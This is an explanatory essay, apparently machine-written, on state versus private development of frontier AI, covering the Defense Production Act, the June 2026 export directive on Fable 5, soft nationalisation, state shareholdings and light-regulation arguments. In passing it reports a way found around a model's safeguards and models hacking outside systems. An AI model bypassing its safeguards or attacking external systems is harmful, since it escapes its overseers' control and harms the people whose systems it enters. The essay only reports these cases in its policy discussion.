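# Private versus state development of transformative technologies, and the checks that should apply

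## The question, and the range of arrangements between private and state control

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change the economy or the balance of power about as much as electricity or nuclear weapons did. States built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies built many of the early electricity networks, which governments later regulated or bought out. Whether states or private companies should build such technologies, and what should restrain whoever does, are therefore old questions. They now apply to artificial intelligence (AI), and most of the historical evidence comes from nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genome sequencing, biological weapons and medicines.

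In late 2026, private companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These companies are called frontier developers, and the American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. China's leading developers are also private or partly private, but according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the state steers them through purchasing, the allocation of computing power and the registration of models, so it has less need to own them. Governments are also customers, and they sometimes test models. US military and intelligence agencies use commercial models, some of them on classified networks, and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to voluntary evaluation by CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, earlier called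 CAISI and before that the AI Safety Institute.

People on both sides of the dispute use "control" of a technology to mean four different things: paying for the work, owning the developer, holding the system, and having release authority, which is the power to decide whether a system may be put into use and on what terms. For AI, who holds the system depends on whose computers store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and who can access them. Different parties can easily have these different kinds of control. A cloud company can hold a model that it did not pay for and has no authority to release, and a state can own a tenth of a developer without any say over its products. Release authority itself covers two separate powers, one to hold a system back and the other to make an unwilling developer supply it.

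### From general law to nationalisation

At the private end of the range, a developer is subject only to general law: contract, fraud, product liability, and export controls, which limit what a company may send abroad or make available to foreigners. Under the next arrangement, the developer must also report to the state what it is building and what its tests found, but the state gains no power to stop it. President Biden imposed such duties on AI developers in a 2023 executive order that has since been rescinded. California and New York have passed their own laws on frontier models, and the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

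As a buyer, the state can influence a company by writing conditions into a procurement contract, and a company that depends on the sale will find them hard to refuse. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which conflicted with limits that Anthropic had written into its contract.

The state can become a part-owner of a company by taking an equity stake, as the US government did with the chipmaker Intel in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* discusses another possible stake. The size of a stake is, by itself, a poor guide to how much control the state gains. An ordinary minority holding may bring only dividends, but a single "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions, can let the state block a sale or a product.

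Next are compelled orders under the Defense Production Act, which are explained below. The contractor-operated laboratory, which the state owns and pays for and a company or university runs, involves more state control. Los Alamos, where the University of California managed the design of the first atomic bombs for the US government, is the standard example. The range ends with full nationalisation, the transfer of a company or its key assets to state ownership. Schneier and Sanders (2026) advocate this on the condition stated in their title, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*.

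### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to turn American industry to military production. The original Act had seven titles. Title II, which Taxpayers for Common Sense describes as the power to requisition property, would have been the obvious way to take over an AI company. Congress let it lapse on 30 June 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025), and the powers over wages, prices, labour disputes and credit lapsed in the same year. A President can use the three remaining titles to give orders to a company or to finance it, but they contain no general power to seize it.

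The Defense Production Act's compulsory powers are in Title I, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two of them. The first lets the government require a company to fill its order before anyone else's. For an AI developer, that would mean giving the government priority access to the same model other customers buy. Agencies use this power regularly, for software as well as hardware. The second lets the President require a company to accept a contract it does not want, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. It has barely used the allocation power since, apart from redirecting medical supplies in the coronavirus pandemic, so the limits of that power remain largely untested.

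Those limits depend on whether the state wants an existing product or a new one. By default, federal regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. If the government demands a model without the developer's usual restrictions on use, it can argue that only the terms of sale have changed, while the developer can argue that an unrestricted model is a product it does not sell to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favours the government in this case. A demand that the developer retrain the model to remove its safeguards looks far more like an order for a new product, and would also raise free-speech questions.

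Threatening to use the Act may achieve as much as issuing an order under it, because refusing an order carries criminal penalties and nobody can be sure how a court would rule. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026, but the two sides did not reach agreement. Lawfare reported that within the week the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of designating the company a supply-chain risk.

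The other two titles are milder. Biden based his reporting requirements on the information-gathering power in Title VII. Title III lets the President lend to, subsidise and buy from industries that matter to defence, and the sums involved have grown large. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the Act since fiscal year 2020, and a Defense Department request of about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime statute into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

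Most of these powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend them for five years but limit Title I priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described a new award in October for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, but that award does not show whether the compulsory powers remained in force after September.

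### Who decides whether a model may be released?

Suppose a company has just finished a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Defenders could use it to repair their systems, and criminals could use it to break in. The table shows whether the company would usually be allowed to release the model under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who owns the developer | Who holds the model | Who decides on release |
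|---|---|---|---|---|
| General law | Investors and customers | Private shareholders | The company or its cloud host | The company, unless a law already forbids the release |
| Reporting duties | Investors and customers | Private shareholders | The company or its cloud host | The company, once it has told the state what the law requires |
| Procurement contract | The state, as one customer among others | Private shareholders | The company, often with a copy on state systems | The company for the public; the contract for the state's own use |
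| State equity stake | Investors, the state among them | Private shareholders and the state | The company or its cloud host | The company's board, subject to any state seat or veto |
| Compelled order under the Act | The state, for what it orders | Private shareholders | The company, plus whatever it must deliver | The company for the public; it may be unable to refuse the state |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | The state | The state owns the laboratory; a contractor runs it | The contractor's staff, on the state's behalf | The state |
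| Full nationalisation | The state | The state | The state | The state |

In the first five rows, the company normally decides whether the public gets the model. A compelled order affects the part of release authority that covers supplying the model, so the state can obtain it for itself without the public getting access.

A government can restrict access to a technology even when a private company developed it. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two Anthropic models already in use, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not specify the security concern, and the company could ensure compliance only by switching off both models for all customers. Global access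 to Fable 5 returned at the end of the month. Fortune (2026) quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic on the model's "alignment" with US interests.

For more than two weeks, the state decided whether a private company's product could be on the market, although it had bought no shares and requisitioned nothing. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to a way around the model's safeguards, and The Cairo Review concludes that cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision between them. A company's place in the table usually indicates who pays and who owns, but it is a poor guide to who can stop a release.

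### Control by steps

In 2024, the AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke used the term "soft nationalisation" to describe a state gaining control over private developers through rules, contracts, access rights and ownership stakes, without taking them over. They were responding to a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the US government would gather frontier AI into a single project modelled on the Manhattan Project.

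Cheng and Katzke started from the premises that private American companies lead in AI and that the US government treats military and technological superiority as a first priority. They expected the government to want more say over AI as it comes to matter more for security, but thought a takeover would be a clumsy way to get it. The industry had absorbed more than $1 trillion of private money, several leading laboratories were embedded in companies each worth more than that, and officials would fear that the country would lose its lead if they removed competition. Smaller measures could meet most security needs. Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen families of them, many ranging from mild to severe. Oversight, for instance, could range from monitoring data to placing permanent government liaisons inside a laboratory, and limits on development could range from disclosure of large training runs,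 through licences, to a ban. The government would combine measures as needed and keep full nationalisation as a last resort. They presented this as a forecast and did not recommend any of it.

The concept of soft nationalisation has no clear lower limit. Banks and airlines are subject to inspections, licensing and reporting duties, but few people would call them softly nationalised. The forecast also relies on obstacles, such as cost, litigation and shareholder resistance, that would deter a moderately worried government but might not stop one that believed a model could decide a war.

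Events in 2025 and 2026 fit the central claim, but they support it less than they appear to. The US government used or threatened to use purchasing terms, compelled supply and export controls, and it took a stake in a chipmaker, but it took over no frontier developer. We would also expect no takeover in those two years if the shock that might provoke one had not arrived. The reporting duties Biden imposed, often cited as the first step, came before the forecast.

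The record fits less well with a steady increase in state control. The Cairo Review describes a sequence in which the state first gains visibility into what companies are building, then a say over particular releases, then a place inside their operations. The US government took these steps out of order. It withdrew the federal reporting duties, threatened compulsion in February 2026, and only in June created a scheme for early access to new models, which Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes as voluntary and free of any licensing requirement. Ten days after signing that order, the administration issued the directive against Fable 5, then relaxed it by the end of the month. Cheng and Katzke were right about the instruments, but the government has so far improvised its moves and reversed several of them.

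### Four checks on the builder

Four kinds of restraint recur in arguments over who should build transformative technologies. Company governance is how a developer restrains itself, through its board, charter and safety policies. One legal form is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Legislative oversight is the power of elected representatives to write laws, grant or refuse money, and question officials and executives. An expiry date like the one in the Defense Production Act is a form of legislative oversight, because a President who wants to keep the Act's powers must ask Congress to renew them.

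Courts hear claims from people harmed by a technology and challenges from companies that think the state has exceeded its powers. Pre-release testing, which the law can require, checks a system for dangerous abilities or faults. The developer, a state agency or an independent evaluator can run the tests. An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests its models or audits its safety practices.

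Some of these checks, such as testing or a board refusing a release, act before harm occurs. A damages suit comes afterwards, and restrains a builder beforehand only through the fear of having to pay. Courts and legislatures can act at either stage. A judge can sometimes grant a temporary restraining order within days, and a legislature can require a licence in advance or hold an inquiry after something has gone wrong.

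The difference between checks that act before harm and those that act after it matters more for a transformative technology than for an ordinary product. Damages work when the harm is small enough to compensate and the builder can still pay. They do little about an engineered epidemic, or about a government that has used a new weapon to put itself beyond the reach of its own courts. But checks that act in advance rely on prediction, so they will sometimes stop things that would have done no harm. In June 2026, every Fable 5 customer lost access over a weakness that Anthropic maintained was limited.

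Ownership also affects which checks are effective. Full nationalisation removes the private board and shareholders who might have refused an order, and it leaves the state testing its own model. Private ownership keeps the developer separate from the tester, but the company can decline the tests until a law makes them mandatory.

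## The case for state development or ownership

People who want a state to build or own frontier AI have different reasons. Some think that only a government can keep the technology from a rival power. Others think that something so dangerous, or so valuable, should answer to voters rather than shareholders. A few members of Congress want officials to study nationalisation in advance, in case the country needs it. These aims call for very different amounts of state control, and the mildest proposal, a government shareholding, may give the state almost none.

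### The security argument

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. If the model is also a weapon, a company that fails to protect the weights is in effect arming other countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecast a single government project, made this argument in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive before the end of the decade, and that even outright nationalisation would become politically possible once security agencies understood this. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

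Harris and Harris (2025), founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, tried to work out in *America's Superintelligence Project* how such a project would run. Over a year they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, former intelligence officers and special forces operators. They concluded that China's government had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory. If so, the American lead is worth little, because China could wait until a company came close to superintelligence, then steal the weights and sabotage the original. The Chinese government may also know more about OpenAI's newest work at any given moment than the American government does, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies.

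A former OpenAI researcher guessed, speaking to Harris and Harris, that companies do not fix their weak security because a laboratory that spends heavily on it falls behind its competitors, while one that neglects it risks only a mild rebuke from the government. Some of the work is also beyond any company. For example, the standards for stopping an attacker from reading a computer's activity through its electromagnetic emissions are classified. Harris and Harris also argue that defence alone will fail, and that the project would need a team running offensive operations against foreign spies and rival projects, which a private company could not lawfully do. One former operator thought that equipment costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data centre, and the centre's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months.

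Much of this evidence is hard to check because the interviewees are anonymous and the published text has many redactions. The incidents on the public record, such as a former Google engineer's theft of AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, show that the laboratories are targets, but not that China has penetrated all of them.

Even if the whole account is right, it supports state protection more clearly than state ownership. Private contractors build fighter jets under strict government security rules, and Harris and Harris treat the jets' supply chains as the standard to aim for. A takeover would not secure anything by itself. Several teams have tentatively concluded that existing data centres could not be upgraded to withstand a hostile state, so a government that nationalised a developer would have to replace its data centres.

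The state's security record is mixed too. Harris and Harris think the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee a national project, because of its experience with supercomputers, secure infrastructure and nuclear non-proliferation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) lists that department's security failures: 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014, a Russian breach of its business networks in 2020, and a foreign breach in July 2025 of the Kansas City plant that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. A new facility isolated from outside networks might be much more secure, but these breaches are evidence against assuming that model weights are safe once a government holds them.

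### Paying for a project and running it

The figures in Harris and Harris count against a common argument for a state project, that only a government can afford one. Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI, which was already close to 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget. The Manhattan Project did not have to match a private industry of this size. They doubted that Congress would replace this spending without a frightening demonstration of what AI could do, and by then it might be too late to build securely.

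They therefore proposed that private investors and the government share the cost. Investors would keep funding more capable models and would profit from any model the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on keeping the systems under control, which investors have little reason to fund. Congress would let unspent money carry over from year to year so that a budget dispute could not stop the work.

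One objection to state development is that officials lack the expertise to run frontier research. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed agreed, including some inside government. They thought the field moves too fast for officials and depends on committing people and money at short notice. Harris and Harris accepted this and proposed that the laboratories do the research while officials supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the systems and the chain of command. Officials would also need to talk directly to technical staff, because some companies reportedly filter what they tell the government.

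This only partly answers the objection. A supervisor who cannot build a model must still judge whether its builders are right that it is under control, and that takes much the same knowledge. The reply also falls well short of the original claim, because it describes a public-private partnership, close to the contractor-operated laboratory, rather than a state that builds AI itself.

### The democratic argument

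Other supporters of public ownership care less about China than about who controls AI at home. The journalist Spencer Ackerman made this case in October 2026 in a column for the news site Zeteo and returned to it the next month. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that a few executives control a weapon of mass destruction. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and another who resigned, accusing the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Outsiders cannot see inside the laboratories, so they cannot tell whether such forecasts are sincere or a way to impress investors. Ackerman thinks either possibility discredits the present owners, and he calls the matter a "sovereignty question".

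The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett made a more cautious case for nationalising parts of the industry in The Business Times in May 2026. *Who should own AI* (Khanna, 2026) summarises their reasons and rejects most of them. They argue that AI can serve both peaceful and destructive ends, like nuclear technology, which states control everywhere. They also argue that a few companies are building systems on which whole economies may come to depend, and that these companies' economic power can turn into political power. Finally, they argue that the public deserves a share of the returns because it paid for decades of the underlying research and produced the data on which companies train their models.

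Khanna replies that inspectors can fence off a reactor and count uranium, whereas AI is code and know-how that has already spread across borders. He concedes that the comparison has some force for the most capable models, which few companies can build. It has little force for chip factories and almost none for the thousands of start-ups that make applications. His reply is fairly compatible with nationalising only parts of the industry, and it narrows Baig and Annett's target to the frontier developers.

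The arguments for state control do not all support the same remedy. If frontier AI is too dangerous for private hands, the state needs the power to stop companies from releasing it. If a valuable technology enriches too few people, the state can tax it, buy shares in the companies that make it or offer its own version, without restricting what those companies release. Advocates of public control also assume that officials will answer to voters, but a government could use the same systems to keep itself in power.

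### Seizing, buying, or building alongside

Ackerman wants the state to seize the companies and pay their owners nothing. Many readers mistook his first column for a bailout plan, and one pointed him to France, which paid industry large sums for its nationalisations in the 1980s. He rejects that model. He proposes using the Defense Production Act to seize the companies, but the Act no longer gives the government a general power to do so. Congress would have to pass a new law, and owners who received nothing would have strong grounds to sue.

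Schneier and Sanders would have the state take over OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies fail in the market. They think the two may never earn enough to satisfy investors, because each model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, and because Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are nearly as good. The state would divide the companies without rewarding their executives or investors. Research would go to public bodies like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress. The computing operations would become something like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

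This plan avoids a fight over the price of a successful company, but its own premises weaken the case for it. If models are interchangeable and free ones are a few months behind the leading ones, the public can already get most of the benefit without taking over a failed developer. Schneier and Sanders answer that the value lies in the scientists and engineers, whose work would stop if the companies collapsed. Their plan also does nothing about danger in the meantime, because a company that keeps making money stays private however powerful its models become.

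The third route leaves the companies in private hands. An older essay, Schneier on Security's *Build AI by the People, for the People*, proposed that the US government fund and direct its own models, which small businesses and non-profits could build on. The state would not need to own chip factories or cloud data centres. The essay argued that buying models from companies would not be enough, because a customer cannot see or control how a company trains its model. A public developer might produce weaker models more slowly, but Schneier thought wider access would justify these drawbacks, and he pointed to open-source software as proof that private companies do not always innovate best.

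The essay put the cost of a single training run at upward of $100 million, which many governments could afford, but cost has since become a bigger problem for this idea. Public models could still be useful without matching the frontier. But a public model does not stop a private company from releasing a dangerous one, so the proposal addresses worries about access and dependence but not Ackerman's.

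### Would the researchers leave?

A nationalised laboratory could fail if its scientists resigned, even if it kept all its computers. Schneier and Sanders would cut the highest salaries to civil service levels and let dissatisfied employees leave for any private laboratory that could still afford them. Those who stayed would have the mission that both companies profess, to develop AI safely and in the public interest. This reply is strongest in the general collapse that Schneier and Sanders imagine, when private salaries would fall too. It is much weaker if only two companies fail, because Google and foreign developers would still be hiring, and it does not help a government that wants to take over a thriving company.

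Researchers are motivated by more than pay, though. Harris and Harris report that during an earlier investigation a laboratory researcher took one of them aside and urged them to recommend nationalisation, and that this researcher was not alone. Such people might prefer a public project, but a few private conversations are not enough to establish how many colleagues would join them.

A contractor-operated laboratory could ease the problem, since its staff work for the contractor and need not be on civil service pay. Security requirements would be harder to reconcile with keeping staff. Harris and Harris note that a large share of researchers at American frontier laboratories are Chinese nationals, and treat this as an espionage risk. They also want staff at the project's data centres to be cleared or to have passed an equivalent check. A project that applied such rules to its researchers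 as well could exclude many of them, whatever it paid.

### Preparing for nationalisation in advance

Someone can doubt that the state should take over AI today and still want the state to have a plan for doing so. Harris and Harris expected the need for a national project to become obvious suddenly, with no time left to design one. Two proposals in Congress apply similar reasoning to nationalisation.

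U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Section 5(b)(8) would require the programme to draw up options for oversight by regulators or the government, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The options are for "preventing or managing" the development of artificial superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise".

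The clause does not authorise nationalisation. Officials would draft options, and Congress would have to pass another law to use them. The wording leaves unclear whether officials should prepare now for a later emergency or begin only once superintelligence looks likely. Only the first reading gives the country the head start that makes a contingency plan useful.

The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than the name suggests. Harris and Harris use the word only for systems significantly better than people at all tasks. The bill includes systems that match human performance across most tasks, if they can also work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals and might be able to modify themselves in ways that escape human control. It also includes systems that can "easily be modified" to have these features. Officials could therefore discuss nationalisation well before anything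 that most researchers would call superintelligence existed.

Other parts of the bill would take effect sooner. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not release a covered model without taking part in the programme. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The government could hold copies of the leading models long before it decided whether to own the companies that made them. An archived copy of the Senate text from February 2026 lists the bill as proposed but not enacted.

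On 18 March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released a nearly 300-page discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) described it as a collection of proposals from Blackburn and colleagues in both parties. Title VI would set up an evaluation programme with the same name as Hawley and Blumenthal's, in the same department. The Foundation for American Innovation reads the draft as directing the department to study nationalising AI laboratories. The official summary from Blackburn's office, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, covers the tests and the ban on releasing a model before its developer complies, but does not mention nationalisation.

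Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* called the nationalisation wording perhaps the most controversial clause in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and reported the sponsors' defence that planning for extreme scenarios is a strength. A contributor to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, welcomed the bill as a foundation for later controls. Opponents can reasonably answer that a ready-made plan makes it easier for a government to threaten a takeover. But a government without a plan can make threats too, as Anthropic found in February 2026, and is more likely to improvise if it carries them out.

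### State shareholdings

In June 2026 President Trump took up the idea of the government owning part of the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that Trump had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM but that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in AI companies. Trump spoke of "almost a partnership with the American public" and said he would invite 12 to 15 executives to discuss the idea, according to press reports collected in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026).

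On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, a stake worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5% as well. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early and linked them to rising political pressure on the company. No deal appears to have followed, and in late August Schneier and Sanders still described a public share in the companies as a proposal.

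A 5% holding of ordinary shares would give the state 5% of the votes, or less if founders and early investors hold shares with extra votes. It would not let the state choose the board, inspect a model or delay a release. For control, the state would need a golden share, a guaranteed board seat or a far larger holding. The revenue is also uncertain, because the state receives a dividend only if the company pays one and otherwise has to sell shares to raise money.

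Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a larger state holding. Under his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 Senate bill, AI companies with more than $200 million in annual AI receipts would pay a tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50% of each class. This would double a company's share count, so an investor who had owned 10% would end up with 5%. Whenever a company issued more equity, it would owe the Treasury enough additional shares to keep the state's stake at 50%. A seven-member commission, with no more than four members from one party, would vote the shares and appoint board representatives, who could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. The fund could pay out 5% of its value to the public each year but could not rescue a failing company.

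With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a decision that needed a majority but could not pass one if the private shareholders all opposed it. It would still have far more say over the companies than a 5% shareholder. Much of the press coverage calls both proposals "public ownership", although they have very little in common.

A stake of either size gives the state a financial interest in a company it regulates. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises this conflict. If a safety rule delayed a product and cut OpenAI's value by a tenth from its March valuation, a government with 5% would lose about $4.3 billion on paper, and one with 50% would lose about $43 billion. Altman's suggestion that every leading company contribute would give officials less reason to favour one company over another, but more reason to be lenient with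 the industry as a whole. Sanders's commission would separate the people who vote the shares from the people who write the rules, but a public that received a yearly AI dividend might still resent any rule that shrank it.

Techdirt pointed to the opposite danger, that a president could demand shares in exchange for leaving a company alone. The government would then be raising money through regulatory threats, and a company that had handed over shares might expect lenient treatment in return.

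## The case for private development with few state controls

Some opponents of state control see even a small government shareholding as a form of nationalisation. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, took this position in a June 2026 essay. He argues that a government with a stake in AI companies would end up deciding which firms deserve support and which uses of AI are acceptable. He thinks companies should make those choices and compete over the results. He accepts taxes and regulations that apply generally, but counts licensing and extensive official reviews among the harms of state control.

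### Thierer's reading of history

According to Thierer, every major technological revolution, especially in information and communications, has brought calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. He thinks the United States came to lead in computing, software and internet services because it let entrepreneurs experiment and fail without asking permission. *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*, published by NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, credits the same "permissionless innovation". In testimony to Congress, Thierer contrasted this "try-first" approach with a European habit of regulating first.

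The R Street Institute essay's most detailed example is the airline industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board used to control American airlines' fares and routes. In 1971, the economist Alfred Kahn warned that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the interests of existing companies with the public interest. President Carter appointed Kahn to the Board later that decade, and Kahn concluded that only abolishing it would help passengers. Thierer describes similar protection in American communications and media, where controls on prices and entry created regional and national monopolies.

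Government controls did harm in these cases, but that is only indirect evidence that refusing controls is beneficial. For more direct evidence, Thierer relies mainly on the internet, which the state also helped to develop. The US Defense Department paid for the network from which it grew, and in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer praises Congress for shaping the market through laws such as the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The internet is a good example of private companies building quickly on publicly funded research under fairly light law.

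The airline example also has a limit, because Congress closed the Board but kept the Federal Aviation Administration, the separate agency that certified aircraft and pilots. Most people who want the state to test AI models are asking for something like that certification. Kahn's warning applies more directly to an AI agency that could decide which companies may enter the market.

### Why leave the decisions to companies?

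Nobody knows in advance all the uses of a general-purpose technology. A radiologist knows which scans are hard to read, and a shipping clerk knows which forms waste time, but no ministry could collect all such knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek, whose 1944 attack on central planning Thierer invokes, held that markets use this scattered knowledge better than planners can. If developers sell access to their models widely, users can discover the uses themselves.

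Competition also corrects mistakes. Officials who choose a poor technical design for a state project may keep funding it to avoid admitting the error. If five companies try different designs, at least one company is more likely to find a good design, and the others can copy it. Thierer points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI developers.

Customers who dislike one company's model can switch to a competitor's, an option they would not have under a state monopoly. Thierer thinks this choice protects free speech as well as quality. The Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer fears that officials with similar influence over an AI company would press it to change what its models tell people.

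Ordinary law can then deal with the harm that remains. Fraud is illegal whether or not it involves a chatbot. Thierer, in *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, quotes a statement that existing laws, including those on data security, apply to AI as they do in any other context. Carroll (2026), in *The Hammurabi solution to AI*, recommends strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its systems cause even if nobody can prove it was careless.

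Many supporters of this view conclude that the state should regulate uses of AI but not the models themselves. John Mitchell of the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, said so in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Industry Largely Cheers Trump Hands Off Approach to AI*. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, compares treating all AI alike to regulating power generation and electric toasters under the same rules. That is a good argument against uniform rules, but it does not support Mitchell's conclusion, because governments regulate power stations as well as toasters, and a frontier model is more like a power station.

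### Electricity and the Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over frontier AI because of its military importance. Critics replied that armies also depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet the US government never put any of these under a single secret project. It bought what it needed from private industry and guarded the last few steps that turned ordinary materials into weapons. A rival with plenty of electricity cannot build a stealth bomber without the designs and the engineers. If AI is a similar input, the state can protect its own military applications without owning the companies that train the models. Nuclear weapons would then be a poor precedent for AI, because the state oversaw far more of their supply chain than it does for most weapons.

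The history of electricity only partly supports the case for private ownership. France nationalised most of its electricity industry in 1946, and Britain followed in 1948. Both countries did this because they decided that the state should own a technology on which the whole economy depended, not because they wanted to build a weapon.

The comparison with electricity also depends on how much work it takes to turn a model into a weapon. When critics made this argument in 2024, models needed a lot of extra software to carry out long tasks by themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems by September 2026. Unlike a power station, a model can also be copied, and a thief who copies its weights gets a nearly finished product. The electricity argument is therefore strongest for the thousands of ordinary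 applications of AI and weakest for the few models that can do serious damage with little further work.

### The White House and self-policing

President Trump has favoured light regulation, though not consistently. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that he postponed an executive order on AI safety in May 2026 because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China. Common Dreams reported that he then signed the order on voluntary early access to new models in June, giving agencies 60 days to develop a framework.

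On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The accord is 308 words long, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Under it, advanced laboratories should follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own work. It also provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", Basu reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

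A company that broke the accord would not break any law, but it might anger the president, who had already shown that he could take a model off the market when he issued the June directive against Fable 5. Trump has also written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. This falls short of Thierer's ideal of general laws that apply to everyone, because companies' freedom depends on one man's decisions.

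Founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week in October were enthusiastic about the hands-off approach, telling the Associated Press that it would raise profits for companies building AI defence and security systems. At one event, an analyst presented the government's $1 trillion defence budget as an investment opportunity, with $13.5 billion of it for autonomous systems and AI. These founders want few rules and a very large government customer. Their support is evidence that the policy is profitable for them, but it has little bearing on whether the policy is safe. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" and said that new generations of models now arrive only weeks apart.

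Some of the industry also wants more law. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that technology companies were preparing a coordinated push for the US government to set a framework for advanced AI by executive order or statute. An industry representative warned that companies would otherwise keep facing unpredictable treatment.

### Cato's case for a narrow law

Juan Londono, a technology policy analyst at the Cato Institute, wants Congress to pass a limited law. In the Washington Examiner in May, Londono wrote that a light-touch approach leaves room for government action but should avoid rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology before anyone fully understands its benefits.

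Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, observes that members of the Congress elected in November want heavy regulation, but that a bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that does not. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Londono thinks this leaves room for a narrow bill that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Such a bill had some Republican support even before the elections. In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said that guardrails on frontier models made sense to him (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*).

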